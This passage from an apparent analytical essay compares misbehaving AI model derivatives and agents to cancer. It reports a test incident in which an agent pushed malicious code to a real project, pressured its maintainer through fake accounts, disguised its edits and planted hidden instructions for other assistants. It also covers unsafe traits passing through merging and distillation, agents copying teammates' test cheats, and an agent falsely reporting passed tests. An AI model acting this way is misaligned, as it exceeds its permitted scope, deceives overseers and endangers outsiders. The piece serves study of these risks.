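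*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) gives a narrower count. It covers pull requests in 10,000 popular projects that were labelled "slop", slang for low-quality AI output, or something similar. The search found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026, with the monthly number rising from 62 in January to 335 in July. But the labels appeared in only 76 projects, and two projects accounted for 42% of the total. One was Hugging Face's transformers, a library used to run open-weight models. The count leaves out bad submissions that maintainers closed without using one of the labels, and it includes some that they rejected on little more than a feeling that AI had written them.

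The best-documented case is curl, a program for moving data over the internet. In April 2019 the project began paying people who found security flaws in it, and this bug bounty produced 87 confirmed flaws for just over $100,000. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* on daniel.haxx.se that more than 15% of reports used to identify real flaws, but fewer than 5% did from 2025. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each to check. Even if three people spent only half an hour each, the work needed to find one real flaw rose from about ten hours to thirty. The project stopped paying on 31 January 2026 to remove the reward for made-up reports.

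The overload continued after that, but its cause changed. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that fabricated reports had practically vanished since the spring. The new reports were mostly accurate, and all of the hundreds received in recent months involved AI. In mid-2025 curl had received about two reports a week. During part of October it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week* (2026). The project reduced the number of pull requests each contributor could have open to two. It also began to handle minor flaws in public, which *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes as part of a survival strategy for maintainers close to their limit.

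In November an automated service from Anthropic sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email, 44 of them rated low. The curl team had asked for the scan. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that somebody else would probably have found the same flaws.

An accurate report breaks no rule and makes curl safer, yet it takes up the same people's time as a false one. Most of curl's present burden is therefore not cheating. The fabricated reports came closer to cheating, because they broke a rule that every contributor relies on and harmed the projects. But the gains went to people seeking a bounty or a better CV. A user winning $500 does not lead to more copies of the language model unless the money persuades others to use the same model, and no study has looked for that effect.

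A drive-by contributor, who pastes in a model's answer and disappears, is a better parallel for the cell that stops doing its share. Reviewing a beginner's clumsy first change used to be worthwhile because some beginners became maintainers. The drive-by contributor takes the review and gives nothing back, and the model doesn't learn from it either. Projects have responded by closing pull requests automatically, requiring approval in advance or refusing outside changes altogether, according to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026). Afroz and colleagues worry that these defences also shut out the newcomers who would have replaced today's maintainers.

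A coding agent that opens pull requests is an agentic derivative, but a person copying from an ordinary chatbot can cause the same trouble. Neither count of pull requests includes a comparison of fine-tuned or merged models with their parents, so the evidence suggests the cause is heavy use of AI in general.

### An attack during a UK test

In July 2026 an agent did something much closer to dissolving the mesh. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing how well models could break into simulated company networks, and its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. The institute had switched on internet access so that agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the models were not in the form available to the public.

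In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It researched the maintainers and created several fake accounts to press one of them to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent people files containing harmful code and planted hidden instructions for other AI assistants. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. An alert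 about traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, exposed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began. The institute then stopped all the runs within an hour. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this and similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had different causes but all involved the same failure, a lack of monitoring.

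According to the institute, the agent was trying to finish its task. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agent not to use the internet in this way. But the agent also went outside the permitted scope in some runs where it had everything it needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain its behavior.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduced a follow-up study of whether Mythos 5 had simply mistaken a real maintainer for part of the exercise. In that study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack with simulated tools, so that nothing reached the internet. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was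 a real outsider. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and harmful. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

A simple misunderstanding would have cleared up as the evidence grew. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would be just as likely to have one. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

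They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
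| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model held back by practical obstacles might attack once they are gone. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly concluded that its tools were returning invented results, and it might behave differently on a real network. The newer Claude models more often suspected that their conduct was being tested, which may partly explain their low rates.

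Unlike the flood of pull requests, this harm depended on the model being an agentic derivative. The same model in a plain chat window could have written the malicious code, but could not have opened accounts or pressured a stranger to accept it. The missing filters also mattered, but they were part of the service around the model, and their absence didn't change its weights. An open-weight fine-tune would run without a developer's filters from the start, but the institute's experiments don't measure how often such models would attack on their own.

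### Does the damage pay?

Invading tumour cells dissolve the mesh because the cells that can do so get through, and their descendants grow on the other side. Mythos 5 also attacked a shared structure to reach something beyond it, the protected piece of data it had to find. But success would not have produced copies of Mythos 5, and the run would have ended either way, so the answer to the third of the four questions, the one about copies, is no. Mythos 5 did break a rule that everyone who installs other people's code relies on, and it put those people at risk.

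An agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Tumour cells that release growth factors similarly change their surroundings for one another. The later agents gained, at most, a better chance of finishing the task.

A lasting gain could still come through training if a developer rewarded success without checking how the agent achieved it, as with agents that ignore an order to stop. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the behaviour stems from training that favours finishing tasks, although they describe their evidence as indirect. The large drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 might mean that Anthropic has selected against the behaviour, or only that the newer model is better at recognising a test. Telling these apart would take detailed records of what training rewarded, which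 the institute did not have.

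## How does cheating pass from one derivative to another?

A mutation in a gut cell passes to that cell's daughters and hardly ever to its neighbours. A tumour changes the healthy cells around it, for instance by drawing in blood vessels, but the vessel cells don't acquire its mutations. Biologists can therefore draw the history of most tumours as a family tree with a single root.

Models inherit by descent too, since a fine-tune starts from its parent's weights, and the Hugging Face family trees record this. But a model can also get traits from outside its own line, much as a bacterium can receive a ring of DNA carrying antibiotic resistance from one that isn't its parent. A trait can therefore become common even if the model it came from leaves no descendants, which complicates the question of whether a rule-breaker leaves more copies.

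### Averaging two models

A merged model is a child of both its parents, so merging is still a kind of descent, but it carries a trait from one line into another. Suppose an ancestor has just two weights, 0.50 and 0.30. Training one copy on French raises the first weight to 0.58, and training another copy on law raises the second to 0.36. The average of the two copies is

$$\frac{0.58+0.50}{2}=0.54, \qquad \frac{0.30+0.36}{2}=0.33$$

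so the merged model keeps half of each change. The hope is that half is enough for both skills.

Merging two parent models by averaging their weights works only if each weight does the same job in both. Two small models trained separately from scratch might each have one internal unit that responds to French and another that responds to law. In the first model, the weights connecting French to the two units are 1 and 0. In the second they are 0 and 1, because the units happened to form in the opposite order. Both models work, since the later parts of each have learned which unit to use. But their average connects both French and law to each unit with a weight of 0.5, so the merged model can't distinguish the two subjects.

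A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orders, and real layers have thousands of units. Copies of one pretrained model keep its order during fine-tuning, which is the main reason that merging needs a common ancestor, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Fine-tuning also moves the weights only a short way. If *E* is a model's error on some task, and *A* and *B* are the parents' weights, then

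$$E\!\left(\tfrac{A+B}{2}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(A)+E(B)\big)\;\le\;\frac{L}{8}\,\lVert A-B\rVert^2$$

where *L* limits how sharply the error curves. Halving the distance between the parents cuts the possible damage to a quarter. The guarantee covers only the error that *E* measures, so a merge can do well on its tasks and still gain or lose a trait that nobody tested.

### Which unsafe traits survive a merge?

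In 2024 Hasan Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the merged model less safe. Newer work suggests that the effect depends on the trait and on the other parent model.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, worked with adapters whose narrow training, on bad medical or risky financial advice, had made models broadly misaligned. They merged these adapters either with each other or with a harmless one, which they scaled to the same size. The table gives the share of broad misalignment that remained:

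| Weight given to the second adapter | Qwen, both misaligned | Qwen, second harmless | Llama, both misaligned | Llama, second harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 25% | 84% | 51% | 86% | 30% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

Merging a misaligned adapter with a harmless one in equal parts keeps half of the misaligned adapter's change to the weights but almost none of the broad misalignment. Merging two misaligned adapters preserves the misalignment, even though one was trained on medical advice and the other on financial advice. Other researchers have found that such training pushes different models in much the same direction, and averaging two similar changes preserves most of the change.

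Merging in a harmless adapter reduced the narrow harm less than the general misalignment. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of the mix, a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice kept 10% of its general misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Someone who tested the merged model only with general questions might judge it safe. Zhou and Rodolà tested only adapters. They used another language model to judge the answers, though a human who rated 62 of them agreed with it 90% of the time.

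Some traits survive a merge with a parent that lacks them. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small Gemma model to grade the harmfulness of medical questions on a four-level scale, and another to refuse harmful requests that use tricks to get past a model's safeguards. The grader was right 77% of the time, and the refuser refused 88% of such requests. When the two were merged in equal parts by four standard methods, the resulting models still refused 81% to 85% of the requests but graded at most 12.9% of the questions correctly, which is worse than guessing.

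Training for refusal had changed the weights of each layer four to five times as much as training for grading, so it dominated the average. Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusal model on far fewer examples to narrow the gap. Three of the four methods still lost the grading skill. The fourth recovered some of it, to 20%, but refused only 29% of the harmful requests. The size of the changes therefore explains only part of the result. The dominant trait here was safe, but averaging would presumably also favour an unsafe trait if training for it had changed the weights enough.

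Geneticists would call refusal dominant, because one parent was enough to pass it on, and broad misalignment recessive. The difference matters most while a trait is rare. Suppose 1% of a model's derivatives carry a trait, and people merge random pairs in equal parts. About 2% of the merged models will have the trait if one carrier is enough, but only 0.01% will if it takes two. People don't choose at random, though, and somebody who wants the trait can merge two carriers on purpose.

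Merging can also restore a trait that fine-tuning has damaged. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025), averaging a fine-tuned model with its version from before fine-tuning reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the new task. Merging an assistant towards the raw text predictor it came from has the opposite effect. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), this lowered the assistant's scores on a toxicity test to roughly the predictor's own level but barely changed its hazardous knowledge.

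Cell fusion is a biological precedent for model merging. In 1969 Henry Harris and colleagues fused malignant mouse cells with normal ones, and the hybrids mostly lost the ability to form tumours until they shed some of the normal cells' chromosomes. Fusion is rare in tumours, but anyone with two related models can merge them in minutes.

### Learning from another model's output

Developers often train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, generated. This is called distillation, and it's a cheap way to copy a skill. The student's weights don't descend from the teacher's, so a family tree of weights shows no link between them.

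In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a trait from unrelated text, and called this subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment. They instructed a teacher model to love cats, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer containing anything but numbers and separators, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named cats more often than before the training.

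Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for models that start from the same weights. In simplified form, let *v* be the small change in weights that gives the teacher its trait. Let *g* be the direction in which a model's weights must move to raise its output on some number task. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *g*·*v*. Training the student to close that gap, at a learning rate η, changes its weights by

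$$\Delta = \eta\,(g\cdot v)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\cdot v = \eta\,(g\cdot v)^2 \ge 0$$

The student can't move away from the teacher, whatever the task. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by *v* = (0.1, 0.1), the student's output changes with its two weights at rates *g* = (1, 2), and the learning rate η is 0.1. The gap between the two outputs is *g*·*v* = 0.3, so the student's weights move by 0.03 and 0.06, both towards the teacher's. If the first weight also influences how the model talks about animals, training on numbers changes that too. The argument fails if the student starts from unrelated weights, because the gap is then no longer *g*·*v*. It is also only a rough guide to the cat experiment, where the teacher's preference came from an instruction and its weights never changed.

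Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to be a reliable channel. They found it only when the student trained through an adapter of certain sizes, and it also depended on the wording around the question. With one adapter, a Qwen model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test opened with the same standard instruction as the training, but only to 12.9% with no opening instruction.

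Later work contradicts part of this. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect without an adapter, by training every weight of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found that a shared base makes the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. When teacher and student came from the same base model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any control student had, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and less than one point.

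Much of the signal in the Pythia experiments was the teacher's overall preference for certain numbers. When Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the training lists with a random draw that kept only this preference, 40% to 92% of the effect remained. No single list would look suspicious to a person checking the data. Most of the detailed experiments used very small models and harmless preferences, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after enough training to damage the student's general language ability.

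Ordinary prose may carry traits further, even between different model families. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes work by Andrew Draganov and colleagues in which a set of answers that were merely concise passed on a bias in this way, and none of their defences reliably detected it.

A habit of deleting files, which might break a rule, can pass from one agent to another through training data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right answer. The teacher then wrote plans for 400 safe tasks, such as listing a directory, and the researchers discarded every plan containing a word like "remove", "wipe" or "clean". Student agents trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared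 with 1.2% for the original model.

That comparison exaggerates the inheritance. Some of the rise came from distillation in general, because students of a teacher that had learned only reversible actions also became more destructive. This general effect vanished once the agents could investigate before acting, but the inherited effect remained. The students then irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, against 6.4% for the original model. The students' rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. Dang and colleagues add that filtering can itself leave a pattern across the data that nobody would notice in single examples.

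Developers choose teachers for their skill, so any unwanted trait passed on with that skill is hitchhiking. ROME's cryptocurrency mining may be an example. The teacher can be a closed model whose weights never leave its developer. Its habits may still turn up in other people's models, though this doesn't benefit the teacher's own copies.

### Copying a teammate's shortcut

Agents in a team can pick up a habit without training. In the most thorough study, Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test, and nearly every agent that saw a teammate's cheat accepted then cheated too. The study had 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, and Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

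Code counts as cheating here if it singles out the inputs of a visible test, breaks the stated rules by changing a value to satisfy a test, or alters the test itself. A general formula that happened to pass counted as honest. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models then checked them without knowing which experiment each came from. Unlike the biological definition, this one doesn't depend on descendants, and Vaid's cheating agents left none. Every agent ran on fixed weights, and a cheater's session ended just as an honest agent's did.

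To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, 64 always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. On one programming problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

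Not all of the cheating spread by contagion. Eleven per cent of 191 is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the first cheats were probably not copies of it. In a follow-up experiment, agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14% of the time, while agents with an empty record never did. This suggests that seeing honest teammates fail acted as a mutagen, causing cheating in agents that had no cheater to copy.

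The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%, growing by a factor of about 1.4 per round. If every cheat had copied one from the round before, each would have led to 1.4 new ones on average, enough for an outbreak to grow. The true number is probably lower, because agents also began cheating independently. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread also depends heavily on the task.

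The cheaters wrote their own code, so they were copying an idea from other agents. One explanation is that a teammate's cheat reveals a method that works. Lone agents cheated in 4 of 60 cases, and in 12 of 60 when they saw a working cheat with no source attached. The other explanation is that agents take a cheat's acceptance as permission. Adding one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Both explanations probably apply, since agents still copied the shortcut 68% of the time after learning it was penalised.

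Models differ in how easily they pick up cheating. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, but from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed unaffected, though other Claude models may not be. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Outside the laboratory, it's harder to tell whether agents picked up cheating from each other or were already inclined to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation investigated the agents that gathered on a message board inside OpenAI and points out that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat on their task. Reading other agents' messages may have encouraged them, or may only have given them better tools for what they were already doing. Vaid avoided this problem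 by choosing which agents saw a cheat, but planted most of the cheats and used only programming problems.

### Infection or cancer?

Among agentic derivatives, cheating spreads more like an infection than a cancer. It can pass between unrelated agents, some models resist it, and most agents lose it when their conversation ends. Removing the cheating agents, as an oncologist would remove a tumor, does little to stop the spread if other agents can still read their work. Nobody has yet tested deleting rejected cheats from the shared record, which is the obvious public-health measure.

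Merging is more like sexual reproduction than infection. A merged model inherits traits from two parents, so a harmful trait from one may disappear in a single generation if the other lacks it, a protection that an infected host doesn't have.

Fine-tuned derivatives can inherit cheating from a parent model or acquire it from outside. A derivative that loses its refusals through further training passes the loss to its own fine-tunes, much as a tumour cell passes on a mutation. A derivative can also pick up a habit from a teacher model's output, and because the habit is then in its weights, its descendants can inherit it. Cervical cancer spreads in a similar way. Human papillomaviruses, which cause nearly all cases, pass from person to person, and each tumour then grows by descent from an infected cell.

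A team of agents' habit of cheating could also pass into a new model's weights if a developer trained the model on records in which agents had cheated and an automatic check had accepted the work. Vaid lists this as an open problem.

Sideways transfer also changes who gains. Biologists call a virus a parasite, not a cheat, because it isn't a member of the body. Vaid's agents were members of a team and broke its rule, but it was the shortcut that multiplied. By the 2015 definition, neither the agents nor the shortcut cheated, because the agents gained no descendants and the shortcut was never a member of anything.

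## Does the comparison with cancer explain more than simpler descriptions?

Cheating that spreads between agents behaves much like an infection, and most fine-tunes that stop refusing requests do so because somebody wanted them to, so neither needs a comparison with cancer to explain it. The comparison is worth keeping only if it helps people predict something that simpler descriptions miss. Cancer biologists have made four claims about cheating cells that are specific enough to test on derivatives, but nobody seems to have tested them.

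### Do cheats on numbers and economics go together?

Aktipis and colleagues found in their survey that cheating on numbers (cell division and death) occurred alongside cheating on economics (labour, resources and environment), and they suggested that a cancer may need both. If derivatives follow the same pattern, models that multiply or persist beyond their limits should also tend to have stopped doing their job, taken too many resources or damaged a shared environment.

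Suppose 500 of 10,000 derivatives have abandoned their role and 200 have spread against somebody's rules. If the two were unrelated, about 10 models would have done both, since 5% of 200 is 10. Finding 60 would support the claim that they are related but wouldn't settle it, because people modify and copy popular models more often. The comparison therefore has to be among derivatives of one parent.

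Biologists mostly found their cases by looking for lumps, and a lump already has too many cells. Tissue with only economic cheating would have no lump, so few people would have reported it as cancer-like. A survey that starts from lumps could therefore find both kinds of cheating together even if they usually occur separately. A survey of notorious derivatives would have the same flaw.

The nearest data come from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the firm 10a Labs. It counts 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had stripped out the safety training. On average, people had repackaged each one 2.4 times. These models lost a role and gained extra copies, as the claim predicts. But without the same figure for ordinary fine-tunes of the same parents, 2.4 could be high, low or typical.

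### Do the same cheats keep arising?

Tumours keep acquiring the same few abilities because, according to Maley and colleagues, each one gives the cell an advantage. The pattern appears even before cancer. *Somatic mutations and clonal evolution in normal tissues and cancer development* (Yoshida, 2026) describes healthy bladders in which separate clones within one sample carry different mutations in the same gene.

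Recurrence alone doesn't prove an advantage, because some genes mutate often. Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, separated the two explanations using cheek swabs from 1,042 volunteers. Silent mutations, which don't change the protein a gene makes, show how fast the gene mutates. If protein-changing mutations are more common than that rate predicts, the cells that carry them must have outgrown their neighbours. By this test, mutations in 46 genes gave cells in the lining of the mouth an advantage.

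People have repeatedly removed refusals from open-weight models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, lists 11,598 of them on Hugging Face. The number of new ones rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. Probably far fewer have separate origins, since 10a Labs found more repackaged copies than originals.

This is also what one would expect if many people want a model that doesn't refuse. To show that losing refusals gives a derivative an advantage, researchers would need an equivalent of the silent mutations, and accidental loss of refusals might serve. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusals, so they could train a hundred copies of a model on harmless material, such as insurance letters, and record how often the copies lose their refusals. They could then look at derivatives whose refusals nobody had tried to remove. If the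 ones that other people build on had lost their refusals much more often than the hundred copies, the loss would seem to help a lineage spread.

Without such a baseline, a strong pattern can mislead. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's listed task differs from its parent's in 23% of cases, and that 95% of those changes fit a single ordering. They suspect that this ordering reflects how developers work, moving from general abilities to specialised ones. According to *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026), half of the child models in some families, including Gemma's, lose their licence information at the first step. Many uploaders probably left a field blank.

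### Does breaking a rule cost the rule-breaker?

Some cheats harm the cheater, as Maley and colleagues' example of fasting shows, and biologists think such harm helped to keep early groups of cells cooperating. In the cheek swabs, mutations that cut the protein short were 31% rarer than chance would predict in genes that cells can't do without, so many of the cells that had them must have died or fallen behind. The effect can also depend on the exact mutation. Cutting the SF3B1 protein short harms the cell, but a few precise changes to the gene help the cell multiply.

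A model's refusals seem easier to separate from its skills. Training adds refusals after the model has its skills, so a fine-tune should be able to lose them without losing much ability. Sokhansanj's tests of modified models fit this, since few of their answers were errors or nonsense. A better test would give each modified model and its parent the same exams in mathematics, coding and honesty, and check whether the models that lost the most ability also left the fewest copies.

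Hosting platforms do little to penalize derivatives that cheat. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Developers may be able to reduce the reward for cheating instead. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, recent evidence suggests that filtering harmful topics out of the pre-training data prevents misuse more robustly. A fine-tuned version of such a model could stop refusing harmful requests but still have little dangerous knowledge.

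### Do cheaters begin to cooperate?

In advanced tumours, cancer cells often cooperate. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (Capp, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) reviews possible reasons. In one breast cancer experiment, a tumour grew fully only when it contained two clones, because one relied on a growth signal the other released. The simplest explanation for such cases is that each clone does what helps itself and the other happens to benefit. Close kinship may also favour cooperation, especially in young tumours.

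Capp and colleagues add another possibility, the "greenbeard" effect, in which carriers of a gene can recognise and preferentially help one another. Some breast cancer cells have a surface protein, CD44, that makes them stick together in the bloodstream. Single cells without it die within two or three days of breaking away.

Capp and colleagues doubt that tumour cells could evolve anything as elaborate as returning favours. In *Evolutionary perspective of cancer* (2015), Arnal, Ujvari and colleagues had already warned against seeing adaptation everywhere. Each cancer must "reinvent the wheel", because whatever it evolves dies with the patient. The transmissible dog tumour is an exception, having spread between dogs for about 11,000 years. About 45 rounds of doubling can turn one cell into 35 trillion, which leaves little time for complex adaptations to evolve. Most available mutations damage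 existing functions. This can remove a limit on cell growth, but creating a complex new function is harder, and even the blood vessels that tumours recruit carry blood badly.

The warning applies even more strongly to derivatives, but they don't need to evolve a new way of cooperating. Agents already know how to work in teams, from human text and from training, and can use that ability for a forbidden purpose. Capp and colleagues suggest that cancer cells do something similar by reusing the cooperative traits of healthy cells. The agents that set up a message board inside OpenAI and the agent in the UK test that left advice for later agents both fit this description.

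Researchers could test whether such agents do more than benefit one another by accident. They could make agents give up something to help, for instance time from their own budgets, and see whether they still do it. They could also look for agents that read the shared notes and add nothing, since Capp and colleagues expect free riders to appear among cooperating cancer cells and sometimes to destroy the group. Another test could draw on the population threshold that Crawley and Tanaka calculated: large populations should grow faster per agent than small ones if their agents cooperate, and at the same rate if the agents merely misbehave side by side.

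### Clones that stay harmless

A clone of cells can break a rule and outgrow its neighbours without doing harm. Lawson and colleagues estimate that in older people 10% to 20% of the cells lining the cheek carry a driver mutation, which helps a clone expand and often appears in cancers. According to Yoshida, sensitive tests find mutant clones in the blood of nearly everyone over 75, yet only 0.5% to 1% of people with detectable clones develop a blood cancer each year. Ageing skin has many cells with as many mutations in protective genes as a breast tumour, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the body sheds most of them before they cause disease.

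Comparing healthy tissue with tumours helps show which mutations are dangerous. In people aged 65 to 85, about 10% of cheek cells have a driver mutation in the gene NOTCH1, and 16% of head and neck cancers have a mutation in that gene. For TP53 the figures are 3% and 69%. A NOTCH1 clone therefore seems about as likely to become cancerous as its normal neighbours. TP53 mutations, however, are 23 times as common in the cancers as in the healthy cells. In mice, Notch1 mutations slowed the growth of cancer cells.

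The same comparison could separate harmless changes to a model from dangerous ones. If 1% of all derivatives had lost their refusals but 30% of the models in malware cases had, losing refusals would resemble a TP53 mutation. A licence change found in 15% of both groups would resemble a NOTCH1 mutation. Epidemiologists compare cases with controls for any disease, so this method depends little on the analogy with cancer.

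Nobody has collected these figures. The nearest are from 10a Labs, which identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use uncensored models and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious. It is unclear how that share compares with the share among applications that use ordinary models. The comparison with clones is also imperfect, because a harmless clone usually needs further mutations to become a cancer, while a harmless fine-tune can become dangerous without changing if somebody else starts using it.

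### The simpler descriptions at their strongest

Most of the harm from derivatives so far is easiest to describe as people misusing a tool. People want a forbidden result, so they make or choose a model that delivers it. For example, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Misuse explains why the same modifications recur, and it fits "breeder" selection, in which people decide what to copy, but it doesn't explain harm that nobody wanted. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) distinguishes agents that people design for illicit goals from unlawful conduct that emerges among agents with lawful goals, such as investment assistants that end up exploiting loopholes.

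If the complaint is a breach of licence, the shared rule is already written down. Of the 908,449 derivatives in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, 13.2% had dropped restrictive terms that they should have kept. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. When records are missing, investigators can still infer ancestry from how models behave. The method in *LLM DNA* (2025) does this, and it placed Microsoft's Orca 2 close to Vicuna, although Hugging Face doesn't record the relationship. But a licence that permits any use gives no grounds for complaint about a model that fakes test results.

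An engineer would start by looking for a fault in one system. Many faults show up in a single copy, and engineers can often trace them to the training data and repair them without counting the model's derivatives. Emergent misalignment, for example, appears in models that nobody has shared. But testing one agent doesn't show what many will do together. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) uses cancer to argue that individually safe agents can still form an unsafe population.

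Infection explains how habits spread between unrelated agents, which descent can't. Moreddu and Levin, who doubt that a computer's "passive parts" could become cancerous, distinguish infection from cancer by origin. A parasite comes from outside, whereas cancer is a failure of the body's own cells to work together. On that view, a bad habit is an infection if an agent picks it up from a shared file, but not if it comes from the agent's own training.

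The least obvious alternative is corruption. In 1996 James Wolfensohn, the president of the World Bank, called corruption a cancer. Bukkuri and Adler (2021), in *Viewing Cancer Through the Lens of Corruption*, instead compared cancer to corruption. They argue that cancer cells obtain large investments of resources by sending signals that take few resources to produce, as a small bribe can bring a large profit. By their definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver responds as though something were true when it isn't, and the sender benefits, whether or not the deception is intended.

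Bukkuri and Adler describe several things that keep signals honest, including the difficulty of sending them and the punishment of liars. In one experiment, ground squirrels became much more alert when they heard a squirrel whose alarm calls had always come with a badger than when they heard one whose calls had not. Like an alarm call, a report that all tests have passed is easy to send, and it stays honest only if somebody sometimes checks the software. For agents that fake results, signaling is probably the strongest rival to the cancer comparison, because it explains why agents benefit from faking and how to stop them, even if they leave no descendants.

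### One coding agent, six descriptions

Suppose a company discovers that a coding agent has been reporting passed tests for software that doesn't work. The agent runs on a fine-tune from Hugging Face whose page lists a looser licence than its parent's. Several teams have switched to it because of its high pass rate. An investigator would look for different things under each description:

| Description | What to look for | What would count against it |
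|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Somebody who trained or told the agent to fake results | Nobody wanted the faking or knew of it |
| Breach of licence | The parent's terms, and proof of ancestry | The parent's terms allowed the change |
| Fault in one system | Faking by a fresh copy that runs alone; bad training examples | The fresh copy is honest |
| Infection | What the agent read before it first faked a result | Agents with no such contact fake just as often |
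| Corrupted signal | Who relies on the reports, and whether anyone checks them | Faking is just as common where people check the software |
| Cheating, as in cancer | Whether faking agents leave more copies than honest ones, and what the company loses | Honest agents spread just as fast |

Several of these can be true at once. Philosophers of medicine have a similar problem with human papillomavirus (HPV). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that cervical cancer is a disease but "HPV-itis", mere infection with the virus, is not. It replies that HPV-itis might still be a useful category for someone trying to limit the virus's spread. The best description depends partly on what one wants to prevent.

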